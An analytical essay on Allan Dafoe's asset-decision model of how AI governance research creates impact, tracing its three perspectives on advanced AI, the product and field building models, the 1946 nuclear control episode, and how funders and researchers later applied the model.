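# Allan Dafoe's asset-decision model of how AI governance research creates impact

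## The 2020 essay and the problem it addressed

Allan Dafoe's asset-decision model is a two-stage account of how AI governance research does good. Research first produces assets, such as technical solutions, insights, competent advisers and trusted connections. Later, when people face important decisions about AI, those assets help them decide well.

AI governance here means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. A paper on the subject changes little until somebody acts on it, so anyone who writes or funds such papers needs a theory of impact, meaning an account of the steps by which an activity should improve the world. Dafoe (2020) presents his theory, the asset-decision model, near the end of *AI Governance*. Most of the essay discusses what advanced AI might be like, how it could do harm, and how widely a small field should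 spread its effort. The model responds to a difficulty created by that earlier argument.

### Dafoe and his readers

Dafoe came to AI from political science. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page, he was a professor at Yale before 2016 and studied peace between great powers. Before that he had worked on technological determinism, the idea that technology drives society more than people steer technology. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he recalled concluding early on that history is more than the sum of everyone's efforts, because a system can counteract effort in one direction. If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, its rivals eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Much of the 2020 essay relies on this reasoning.

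At Oxford, Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), now a non-profit separate from the university. He was its director when he posted the essay on 17 September 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. In 2021 he left for the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, where he is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, according to GovAI's *Team* page. He told 80,000 Hours that he had already been informally advising two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. He expected that working inside DeepMind would help him understand the company's decisions better and reach more of the people who make them, which is the second stage of the model applied to his own career.

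Dafoe wrote the essay mainly for longtermists, people who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They worry especially about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Dafoe cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, including a 1 in 10 chance of one caused by AI that does not share human aims. Ord's figure for nuclear war is 1 in 1,000. Dafoe wanted to persuade these readers, who already took AI seriously, to prepare also for more conventional scenarios than the ones they usually discussed.

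### Three perspectives on advanced AI

Many longtermists start from what Dafoe calls the superintelligence perspective. They imagine one or a few AI agents with cognitive abilities vastly beyond any human's, and fear that people will lose control of them. The perspective is most useful if progress is sudden, for example because AI systems rapidly improve themselves. It raises two governance problems. The first is managing competition, since developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race will cut corners on safety. The second, which Dafoe calls constitution design, is settling who controls the superintelligence and how its developer shares the gains. Progress on such problems can substitute for technical progress, because a less intense race leaves more time for safety work. It can also depend on technical progress, as when better verification methods make an international agreement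 possible.

In the ecology perspective, many AI systems exist side by side and no single agent dominates. Some act like agents, others more like services or corporations, and collectively, or together with people, they surpass what humans could otherwise do at strategically important tasks. Dafoe gives two examples. In Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, machine agents have displaced humans from the economy without a superintelligence ever taking over. Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services* predicts a large number of narrow superhuman services, which Drexler thinks would be easier to build safely than a single general agent.

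Dafoe's remaining perspective treats AI as a general purpose technology, in some ways like steam power, electricity or computers. It doesn't require assuming that any AI system is an agent, or even very powerful. Fairly mundane advances in sensors, robotics and digital communication could reduce labour's share of income, make surveillance and repression cheaper, concentrate markets in fewer firms and undermine nuclear stability. Dafoe thought this perspective was the closest to how most economists and policy analysts see AI.

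Dafoe argues for taking all three perspectives seriously, partly on logical grounds. A superintelligence outside human control would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but such a catastrophe could also happen without one. Critics who think the superintelligence perspective assumes too much can therefore reject it and still have reason for alarm. The perspectives are also compatible. Someone who fears superintelligence most still has reason to study AI as a general purpose technology, because AI's ordinary effects on economies and armies will shape the politics of the world in which a superintelligence would appear.

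### Misuse, accident and structural risk

The choice of perspective affects where people look for the cause of a harm. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when the user means to do harm. In an accident, an AI system causes unintended harm that its developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. In both cases, some person or group could have averted the harm with better motives, more care or more knowledge, and the obvious time to intervene is just before someone deploys or uses the system.

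In structural risk, by contrast, the harm arises from competition, incentives or institutions. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to fault any one person or group for these harms, or to find one that could have prevented them by acting differently.

Dafoe had developed the idea the year before with Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student at Yale. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguished kinds of risk by how much the risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. Risks from misuse or accidents should fall considerably, while structural risks would stay about the same. They compared structural risk to an avalanche, for which it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

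AI and structure influence each other. The main example of AI changing structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state might feel pressed to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 is an example of structure affecting AI. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive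 who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

The Uber case also suggests that the three labels work badly as separate categories. The crash was an accident that better engineering might have helped prevent, but career and market pressure made it more likely. It seems more useful to treat the labels as three questions to ask about the same event.

Competition is the most important structural force in the essay. Dafoe generalises from the race that makes developers cut corners on safety, arguing that competition pushes people to sacrifice anything of value that trades off against winning. He calls this value erosion, and lists privacy and relative equality among the values that may already have been eroded. One reader, commenting on the essay, objected that competition often improves safety, since people will pay extra for safe cars and safe baby products. The reader attributed the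 trouble with AI to externalities, the harm that an unsafe system does to third parties.

In his reply, Dafoe specified that by safety he meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, and in particular whatever part of it does not help the developer win. He defined competitive pressure as the derivative d*p*/d*x*, where *p*(*x*) is a developer's probability of winning when it invests *x* in the race and its rivals' investment stays fixed. The derivative is close to zero if the contest is a lottery or one side is hopelessly behind, because extra effort barely changes the odds. It can be large when the rivals are almost level. Some developers then drop out, and the rest move resources from everything else into winning. Dafoe agreed that externalities can make this much worse, but held that it happens without them, as in an auction where every bidder pays and all of them use up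 resources competing for one prize. The reply is persuasive, but it leaves a narrower claim than the essay's wording suggests. Competition erodes the values that do not help anyone win, but it may strengthen safety where customers reward it.

Dafoe also explains why longtermists should care about harms that fall short of extinction. He uses Ord's notion of a risk factor, something that raises existential risk indirectly. Policies that reduce smoking can prevent more cancer deaths than investment in chemotherapy, even though chemotherapy acts much closer to the death. Similarly, a war between great powers would leave humanity less able to act together against global dangers, and democracies that can no longer deliberate competently would be worse at shaping advanced AI.

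### From uncertainty to a broad portfolio

The best way to divide money and people depends on which perspective is closest to the truth. If superintelligence is likely to emerge soon from rapid self-improvement, a few groups matter far more than everyone else, and the priority is to ensure that they have a good culture, safety expertise and sound organisation. If the ecology or general purpose technology perspective is closer, the total danger may be just as high, but the danger and the chances to reduce it are spread over many scenarios. Existing institutions would then do more to determine the outcome, and the field would need people who understand nuclear command systems, competition law or labour markets.

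Dafoe does not assign probabilities to the perspectives. He sees value in each and is very unsure which dynamics will prove critical, so he concludes that the field needs a broad and diverse portfolio of work. He compares such a field to a "Metropolis", a hub with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, and contrasts it with an "Island", a community of people who worry about the long-term risks of AI and talk mainly to one another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already called for engineers and ethicists to be joined by social scientists and historians, who, they argued, spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody wanted.

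Uncertainty alone does not quite justify the conclusion. A funder who wants only the highest expected return should put everything into the option that seems best, however uncertain, unless returns diminish as one area receives more money or work in one area makes work in another more valuable. Dafoe does not make this argument explicitly, but the essay offers some support for both conditions. The field is new and neglected, so the first few experts on almost any topic could probably still discover a good deal. Policy areas also interact. For example, great-power rivalry and competition policy towards AI companies affect each other.

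The field's small size complicates the matter. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Sam Clarke guessed that only around 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects. Spread across nuclear strategy, economics, law and machine learning, they would number only a handful in each. This is an argument against trying to cover every subject from within the field, and may be the best reason to prefer the Metropolis, which can draw on outside experts without employing them.

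### One field or several?

The breadth of the portfolio raised doubts about whether AI governance is a single subject. Pongo, a commenter on the essay, named two groups the field was supposed to include: people steering a Manhattan Project for superintelligent AI, and people securing policies to protect equality as ordinary AI spreads through the economy (*All of Pongo's Comments + Replies*). Pongo found the two easier to think about separately. Markus Anderljung, now principal researcher at GovAI, replied that the expertise overlaps, since the history of nuclear weapons, for instance, might inform work on both. He added that specialisation could wait because nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing.

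Pongo accepted the point about specialising early but doubted that the topics overlapped. Studying nuclear weapons does not obviously reveal much about inequality, and a world of many companies building interacting AI services looks quite different from the development of a single bomb. Anderljung granted that someone preparing for the Manhattan Project scenario should not begin with inequality, and he thought the field should therefore define sub-fields over time. Pongo also pressed for a definition, because Dafoe's phrase about navigating the transition to advanced AI seemed to cover the whole problem of AI risk, and suggested "all the non-technical stuff". The suggestion met with approval in the thread, along with an admission that a negative definition is not very satisfying. In the end, Pongo was willing to use the name as a label but remained unconvinced that any positive definition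 would cover the same work.

Pongo's position on expertise seems more convincing, at least for the two cases in dispute. The argument about timing is stronger and can succeed without much overlap, but it assumes that the pressing problems will become clear early enough for people to specialise in them.

Dafoe later defended breadth more fully in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He argued that the field should be inclusive because lessons transfer between problems and one policy can often serve several of them. He compared controlling advanced AI with the old political problem of keeping armies, corporations and parties under control, and expected the two problems to become entangled as AI gives some of these bodies more power. He also replaced his three perspectives from 2020 with three lenses, viewing AI as a general purpose technology,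 an information technology and an intelligence technology. Each is roughly a special case of the one before. The perspectives were partly competing guesses about the future, whereas the lenses describe one technology at different levels of detail, which makes it easier to argue for a single field.

Dafoe's 2020 essay did not settle how to divide up the field. Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, found that people inside and outside the field were still unclear about its research programmes. Maas sorted the literature by whether each work clarifies problems, identifies options or proposes policies, so he did not have to divide it by scenario.

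Dafoe himself raised another drawback of breadth. People who give some weight to nearly every topic have many more comparisons to make when choosing what to work on than people who dismiss most topics, and he wrote that the problem of prioritising had become "harder and more important". His asset-decision model addresses the narrower question of what research within any given topic should aim to leave behind, and he did not go on to rank the topics themselves.

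The shift makes sense for someone who cannot tell which decisions will matter. A report on the wrong question may be worth very little, but an adviser who learned a lot by writing it could still help with an unforeseen decision. Dafoe so guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside its written answers. The model fits less well with his account of structural risk, in which changing one person's decision may have very little effect.

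## How research produces assets

The asset-decision model applies within a topic, after someone has chosen one from the broad portfolio. Dafoe works backwards from the "impactful decisions" that he says AI researchers, activists, public intellectuals, chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state will eventually make.

The assets that research should have ready for decision-makers are technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of risks, a more cooperative worldview, well-motivated and competent advisers, and credibility, authority and connections for those advisers. Some are easier to pass on than others. An engineer can write down a technical solution for a stranger to use, but an adviser's judgement is available only while the adviser is. A shared perception of risks requires many people to hold it, perhaps including people in rival companies or governments.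 Researchers build assets before they know which decision the assets will serve, so those that would help in many situations have an advantage over those that suit only one.

The two stages do not determine which assets deserve the most investment. Dafoe contrasts a narrow answer, the product model, with a broader one, the field building model.

### Products and fields

On the product model, research is valuable mainly because it answers specific, important questions. The model suits applied research on a well-defined problem. Funders of COVID-19 vaccine research, for example, could foresee that most of its value would come from a usable vaccine. Dafoe thinks the model is popular partly because researchers have reasons to perpetuate it. Grant applicants benefit from telling a concrete, compelling story about their project's value, and researchers' careers depend heavily on finished work.

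*Why scientific research is less effective in producing value*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes similar pressures across science. Researchers tend to choose questions that will yield publishable results, rework their applications around whatever subject is attracting money, and design studies they can finish in one to three years. Impact is very hard to measure and papers are easy to count, which probably makes papers an attractive substitute.

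Dafoe's field building model puts most of the value in the growth of the field and in its people's insight, expertise, connections and authority. Dafoe names five kinds of asset beyond the written product:

- diverse expertise that people bring to AI governance from elsewhere;
- greater competence among the researchers themselves, as a by-product of their work;
- intellectual authority and prestige for people with thoughtful views on the long-term risks of AI;
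- a larger field, with a wider network, better career paths, access to more pools of talent and more room for junior people;
- the screening, training, credentialing and placing of junior researchers.

All five concern people within the field. Dafoe's general list of assets also includes a shared perception of risks and a more cooperative worldview, which do not appear here. These depend on what people outside the field come to believe, and they get little attention in either model. A reader could therefore accept the two stages and still think that both models miss something important.

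### The 80% estimate

If Dafoe is right that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the product, the research as a whole is worth about five times as much as its product. In a footnote, he guesses that the product accounts for more of the value of technical AI safety research, but still less than half.

These multiples are sensitive to small errors in the estimated share. If a share *s* of the value lies outside the product, the total is 1/(1 − *s*) times the product's value, which is about 3.3 times at 70% and 10 times at 90%. If Dafoe's estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points, "five times" could be anywhere from about three to ten.

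Dafoe does not say how he arrived at either figure. He does not describe a set of projects he assessed, or say whether he means the average project so far or the next one funded. The numbers are the impression of an experienced research director who also had a professional interest in the value of research centres.

Even if the figures are right, they would not change how a funder ranks projects unless some projects produce more assets than others. Suppose one project yields a report worth 10 units and nothing else, while another yields a report worth 4 units and, in line with Dafoe's average, a further 16 in trained people and useful contacts. A funder who counts only reports would prefer the first project by 10 to 4, but one who counts everything would prefer the second by 20 to 10. The essay offers no evidence about how much projects vary in this way.

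### Why good papers still matter

Dafoe concludes that it may be best for most people to concentrate on producing good research. He admits this is ironic, because his model might seem to imply that researchers should spend less time on papers and more on training and networking. He compares this with government funding of basic science. Officials award grants and fellowships mainly on the merits of the research, but the policy case for the spending usually rests on by-products, such as national expertise, networks of talent, spin-off businesses and the capacity to absorb new science.

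The comparison suggests that the two parts of the value are hard to separate. Researchers become more competent by seriously attempting hard questions, and they earn authority when other people think their answers are good. A junior researcher's paper also gives senior colleagues something to judge. So a funder who stopped paying for papers could not expect to keep the other 80% of the value.

On this reading, the model changes a funder's work more than a researcher's. The researcher still tries to write the best possible paper, while the funder also asks who will write it and what that person will be able to do afterwards. But research can be publishable without being good. According to *Why scientific research is less effective in producing value*, a researcher can often do better by publishing several weak papers on unimportant topics than a few good ones on important questions. The overview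 also describes applied researchers who assume they know what their users need without asking them. A field that selected people for publishable research could grow quickly and give them academic prestige without making them very useful to diplomats.

In another footnote, Dafoe writes that the product model fits better as particular problems become clearer, more urgent and in need of a written solution. His 80% estimate is therefore a guess about a young field with poorly defined problems, and it should fall as they become better defined. Even in his extreme case, drafting a constitution for an important new institution, he expects experts' tacit knowledge, which they cannot easily write down, to remain critical.

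### Planning for the international control of AI

The essay's main example is the international control of AI, which Dafoe regards as one of the most important problems in the field. He imagines a future in which intense competition in AI research, especially military research, puts the whole world at risk. Nobody can yet know how strong governments will be, what the danger will look like, who will believe in it, or which parts of AI development anyone could control. He predicts that trying to write a plan many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail".

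He still thinks people should try, because anticipating complications and thinking through solutions gives them insight they can adapt later. He quotes Eisenhower's maxim that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. His evidence is partly personal. He says he has learned a great deal about international control from research, reading and conversation, and that he finds the lessons hard to write down but could draw on the most important of them in whatever situation arises. This is plausible, since experts in most professions know more than they can write down. But other people cannot check unwritten lessons, and people can feel well prepared when they are not.

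### Wells and Szilard

Dafoe also draws evidence from outside the field, using the example of nuclear weapons. He writes that H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and so helped the physicist Leo Szilard to foresee, and act on, some features of a nuclear world, including the need for global control to avoid an arms race. Wells's influence on Szilard is less certain than this suggests. According to the Nuclear Museum, Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, published in 1914, triggered Szilard's fascination with atomic energy. But the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article reports that Szilard considered the story mere fiction and did not credit it as an inspiration.

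Szilard's foresight is better established. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, summarises a case study of it by the researcher Katja Grace. Szilard correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction. It is unclear whether he wanted to keep the technology secret or to interest the military in it, but the patent achieved neither.

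Szilard's patent shows that planning can be useful even when the plan itself is not. Most of the reactions in it would not have worked, because nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. But when physicists announced fission in early 1939, Szilard had already spent years thinking about chain reactions and did not have to catch up. He persuaded colleagues to withhold sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper. That same year, Szilard and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb.

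Preparation let Szilard act early and sensibly, but it gave him little control over the result. MIRI concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Roosevelt responded to the warning by creating an advisory committee, which does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

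### The plan of 1946

Dafoe emphasises that the failed attempt at international control of atomic energy in 1945–46 turned on details no early planner could have known, from bargaining over Eastern Europe to the temperaments of a few officials. The most serious plan was Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's fissionable raw materials and run every activity with military potential. Dafoe writes that the plan depended on the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer, that General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and that Bernard Baruch in the end distorted it and advocated it poorly.

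Six months after the essay, Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe published a much longer study of the episode, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). It largely confirms the essay's account of Oppenheimer, who did most of the drafting and had to teach his fellow consultants how atomic energy worked. Bush, who had directed wartime research for the US government, sat on the committee that supervised the report's five authors but was not one of them. In November 1945 he had written an earlier plan for moving to international control in stages.

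Oppenheimer's expertise also led to the weakest part of the plan, his suggestion to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that it could still run a power station but could not easily be made into a bomb. This would have let governments keep civilian reactors while an international body controlled everything dangerous. Other scientists and Groves soon objected that denaturing was impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the planners could plausibly have seen this at the time.

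Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, tried to replace the consultants with his own technical advisers. His influence over the wider debate may have been more harmful. He usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and he persuaded President Truman that the American monopoly would last. Bush and the chemist James Conant had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Groves had expertise, authority and trusted access, all of which are on Dafoe's list, and his use of them made American policy worse. The list's qualifier "well-motivated and competent" is therefore important, as is having someone who can tell which advisers meet it.

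Accounts differ on how much Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American proposal to the United Nations, changed the report. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he largely accepted it as his own and made one major change, adding guaranteed punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe describe further changes. Baruch's plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to give up anything comparable, and returned mining and refining to private companies. The charge that he "distorted" the report seems fair if these changes mattered, but Zaidi and Dafoe also give reason to doubt that the changes decided the outcome.

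### How far one case goes

The nuclear case does not really test Dafoe's prediction about early plans, because it includes no detailed plan made many years in advance. The consultants wrote their report in early 1946, months after the United States had used the bomb. The proposals of 1944 were only a year or two ahead of events and lacked detail. Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt, for instance, did not explain how international control would work. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, serious thinking started late, largely because the bomb was secret.

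Dafoe's main illustration also shows written products having more influence than the field building model might suggest. Bush's stages reappeared in the State Department's plan a month later. Within three months the consultants' report had become the basis of official American policy. Dafoe predicts this in a footnote for urgent problems that demand a written answer, but it means the illustration comes from the conditions in which he thinks the product model works best.

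The evidence that planning helps is mixed. Many of the early proposals were vague and took little account of how the Soviet Union would respond, so more preparation would probably have improved them. But planners also need accurate information, which practice at planning can't supply. In January 1946, American military planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs. They didn't know how many the country had because the number was secret, and even at the end of that year it was only about seven.

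Better plans would probably not have produced an agreement either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would not have been enough, because the Soviet government would have seen any inspection scheme open enough to reassure the Americans as a mortal threat. Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of control. The Department of Energy history likewise describes a debate in which neither side showed any inclination to compromise. Capable advisers on both sides might have made very little difference, as Dafoe's account of structural risk would suggest.

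Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that control might have succeeded in very different circumstances, such as if policymakers had seen the dangers of an arms race far more clearly and cared far more about the long term. That would be a very large-scale example of a shared perception of risks, the asset that Dafoe's five kinds of field building leave out.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is in some respects a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people formed beliefs and made choices along the way, and giving less weight to how it ended. They also list many ways in which AI differs, including that private companies lead its development, knowledge of it is more widely spread, and outsiders would find it harder to verify what a country is doing. Used in this way, the case reasonably supports the modest claim that experts need to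 adapt to circumstances and have the trust of those in power. It gives little support to the claim "almost guaranteed to fail" and none to a figure of 80%.

### Control over a field

A reader raised a different objection in an online forum thread that quoted Dafoe's passage on the two models. The reader compared founding a scientific field to a capital investment that makes later knowledge easier to obtain, and asked how anyone could control the investment after making it. The reader observed that institutions tend to defend themselves. AI research began as a field decades ago, and it is now questionable whether humanity can steer it towards safe AI. People who worried about safety had to create a new field and try to influence the old one partly from outside.

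The same reader doubted that founders could simply direct the people they recruit. Good researchers are independent-minded and in demand, so a new field has to compete for their attention. On this view, a good research product persuades capable people that a question deserves their time. That gives Dafoe another reason to value good papers, but it also means that recruits join, and may leave, for their own reasons.

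The objection is more serious for the field building model than for the product model. A published answer remains available even if its author changes sides, but trained people can take their skills and reputations to any employer, including one whose decisions the founders hoped to restrain. Dafoe could reply that he never wanted a centrally controlled field, since his Metropolis depends on outsiders with their own views. He also prefers people to plans because people can adapt to situations nobody foresaw. But they can also change their aims, and nothing in his model prevents this.

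## How funders and researchers have used the model

### A funder without agreed goals

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had more trouble finding people to fund than controlling them afterwards. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021), he wrote that his programme had struggled since about 2015 to find enough grants that met its standard. He cites Dafoe's asset-decision and field building models in a note on grants for scholarships, career advice and professional networks.

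This stretches the model a little. Dafoe was explaining why research is worth more than its written answers, and he did not claim that a scholarship or a networking event would produce the same assets without the research. The citation is also not an independent endorsement, since Dafoe thanks Muehlhauser for input on the essay, along with Asya Bergal, who joined the same funder in 2021.

Muehlhauser describes three bottlenecks that made one another worse. Very few people shared his longtermist outlook (he guessed a few thousand worldwide), and fewer still had the skills for AI governance. He mostly funded other people, but to choose among them he needed to know which intermediate goals to support. An intermediate goal is a nearer aim, such as passing a particular regulation, that should make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. He didn't know which goals qualified, or even which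 would do more good than harm. Research might have helped, but he found it hard to define useful projects for people who didn't approach the subject as longtermists, so the work fell back on the same few people.

He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and reported "very little consensus". They even disagreed about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower existential risk. Dafoe's preference for adaptable advisers over fixed answers would appeal to a funder facing this disagreement.

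### Preparing for crunch time

Muehlhauser's advice to individuals follows similar reasoning. He suggested they consider building skills and credibility over many years, so that they could help put good ideas into practice once someone had worked them out. He especially had in mind a possible "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which the most important decisions about advanced AI might be made. He guessed that if one comes before 2100, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions to fall to technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, to leading AI companies, and perhaps to a few semiconductor firms.

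He did not argue for these guesses, and he warned that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time. The advice also depends on the field answering its strategic questions in time. Someone who has a minister's trust but doesn't know which policy would help has only part of what Dafoe's second stage requires.

Muehlhauser was cautious about research meant to supply the answers. Several people, including him, had tried it, and it wasn't obvious that they had gained much more clarity. He recommended that most people first study widely, talk to veterans and work in a government or a top AI company. Dafoe treats competence mainly as a by-product of research, whereas Muehlhauser thought this kind of research required a lot of competence from the start.

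Open Philanthropy also tried to collect existing views by commissioning Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 knowledgeable people in October and November 2022 and drew 107 responses. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. ChatGPT was released at the end of November, and a member of the team later wrote that this and other events had created new policy opportunities and left the survey with some odd omissions. The list of goals remained useful as an overview, but it shows how quickly a written product can become outdated in this field.

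By April 2023 Muehlhauser was willing to name some goals. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), he wrote that "much has changed" and listed measures such as licences for developing the most advanced models, tracking of cutting-edge chips, and compulsory reporting of certain AI incidents. He thought closer analysis might still show any of them to be harmful, and none was detailed enough to implement immediately. Within a year he had gone from weakly favouring subsidies for American chip manufacturing and AI research to weakly opposing them, and he said more analysis could reverse his view again. He had also become an unpaid board member of Anthropic, a leading AI company, so he was much closer to the kind of decision he had advised others to prepare for.

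Agreement has grown most on specific safety practices. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports overwhelming support among 51 experts for measures such as outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. Broader strategy remains unsettled. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, by the AI Futures Project, says that strategy for artificial general intelligence "lacks a shared vocabulary", and the group is entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies.

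The shortage of people has changed more clearly. The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowship (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*), though many of them may have been unsuitable. Coefficient Giving's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years. Most of that money is held up because very few advisers can find and vet projects. In Dafoe's terms, the funders now lack competent advisers of their own.

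### Clarke's classification and two neighbours

Sam Clarke used Dafoe's distinction to describe the field as a whole. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* describes a range of work, from strategy research, which looks for good high-level goals, through tactics research, which looks for plans to achieve them, to developing, advocating for and implementing policies. For most of these activities, Clarke gives one story of direct impact and another of indirect impact.

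Clarke equates the direct story of how tactics research has impact with Dafoe's product model, and the indirect story with the field building model. It can therefore make sense to work out a plan before anyone has shown that its goal is a priority.

Clarke extends the argument about indirect impact to policy work, which Dafoe's essay had not covered in detail. Drafting and promoting a policy teaches people how policymaking works, and Clarke wanted them to start learning before crunch time. An unused research paper does little damage, but Clarke warns that a badly designed law can make a better one harder to pass later.

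The classification has a separate category for work done only to build the field, such as running an introductory course. This makes it easier to see that such work needs its own evidence.

A researcher at the University of Cambridge, commenting under Dafoe's essay, proposed a four-part strategy: understand the risks, develop solutions with policymakers and technologists, put those solutions into practice through extensive engagement, and build a global community. The researcher thought this had a lot in common with the field building model. It differs mainly in treating engagement as a separate task. Dafoe wants experts to have trusted access when a decision comes, but his two stages do not include the work of using that access. The Cambridge strategy also involves policymakers while researchers are still developing solutions, which should make unusable solutions less likely.

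Matthijs Maas used similar vocabulary in a 2022 series on strategic perspectives in the field, where he listed mapping "current assets" (existing institutions, talent and funding) as one task. He did not link the term to Dafoe's model, and the resemblance may be a coincidence. Maas also questioned whether the field needs everyone to agree on a strategy. He suggested that it might be enough for each group to have a clear one, provided the groups do not seriously undermine one another. On that view, the lack of consensus that troubled Muehlhauser would matter less than whether the projects are compatible.

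### An illustrative choice between projects

None of these writers gives a method for comparing a report with a training programme. A simple formula can make the comparison more concrete. It is an illustration and does not come from Dafoe:

value = number of decisions × chance that each arises in time × chance that the asset reaches the decider × gain

Suppose a funder can afford either a report on one pending rule or a course for advisers who could help with four later decisions. The report is more likely to reach the right official because its subject and audience are known. Each improved decision is worth 10 units, though all the numbers in this example are invented.

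| Project | Decisions | Arises in time | Reaches the decider | Gain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a pending rule | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Training, four decisions possible | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 |
| Training, time for only one decision | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 |

Each decision the advisers have time for adds 1 unit, so they need time for at least two of the four to make the training worth more than the other project. Crunch time could therefore favour either project. It would make trained advisers more valuable by bringing many important decisions, but a short one could end before they were ready, or bring so many decisions at once that they could attend to only one.

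With four decisions, the training would be worth only as much as the report if the chance of reaching the decider fell from 20% to 9%. The formula assumes that advice always helps. If advisers had a 70% chance of improving a decision by 10 units and a 30% chance of making it worse by 10, the average gain would be only 4 and the training would be worth 1.6. The report could be wrong too, but it is easier to check before anyone acts on it.

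### The dispute over building capacity

Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, thinks too few people choose work like the training course. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), she argues that many recent or prospective hires at research and policy organisations, including GovAI, could start or help start organisations that bring in and train others, and would have more impact by doing so. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

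She begins by arguing that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field for life has nearly doubled the impact of their own career. If the friend would otherwise have done something unrelated, a month spent on recruitment would be worthwhile with only a 1 in 480 chance of gaining a forty-year career. But if the friend would have joined anyway and only starts six months sooner, the chance of success has to be better than 1 in 6.

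Bergal's main evidence that such efforts work is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. The most common were university groups (25%) and 80,000 Hours (20%). 80,000 Hours, itself one of the projects being assessed, cites the survey in *AI safety fieldbuilding* to support the same kind of work.

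Bergal acknowledges several biases. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations, and people answering a funder's survey may have been more likely to think of projects it had funded. The answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022. More fundamentally, the survey covers people who had entered the field or were likely to, and leaves out those who attended a university group and then did something else, so it can show that these programmes often feature in successful careers but not how often participants succeed.

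The personal accounts Bergal collected suggest that the effects of capacity building vary a lot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said Apollo would not exist without MATS, which trains new researchers under experienced mentors. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, said a GovAI fellowship and a career grant got his career started much faster, but thought he would probably have entered AI governance eventually. Bergal selected the accounts herself and says she has no rigorous way to compare capacity building with direct work.

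In the replies, one commenter predicted that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and said they would already give beginners less priority. Others answered that the prediction applies less to policy and communication, and that newcomers often do useful work within a year. If they are right, a short crunch time is less of a problem for training than the worked example suggests.

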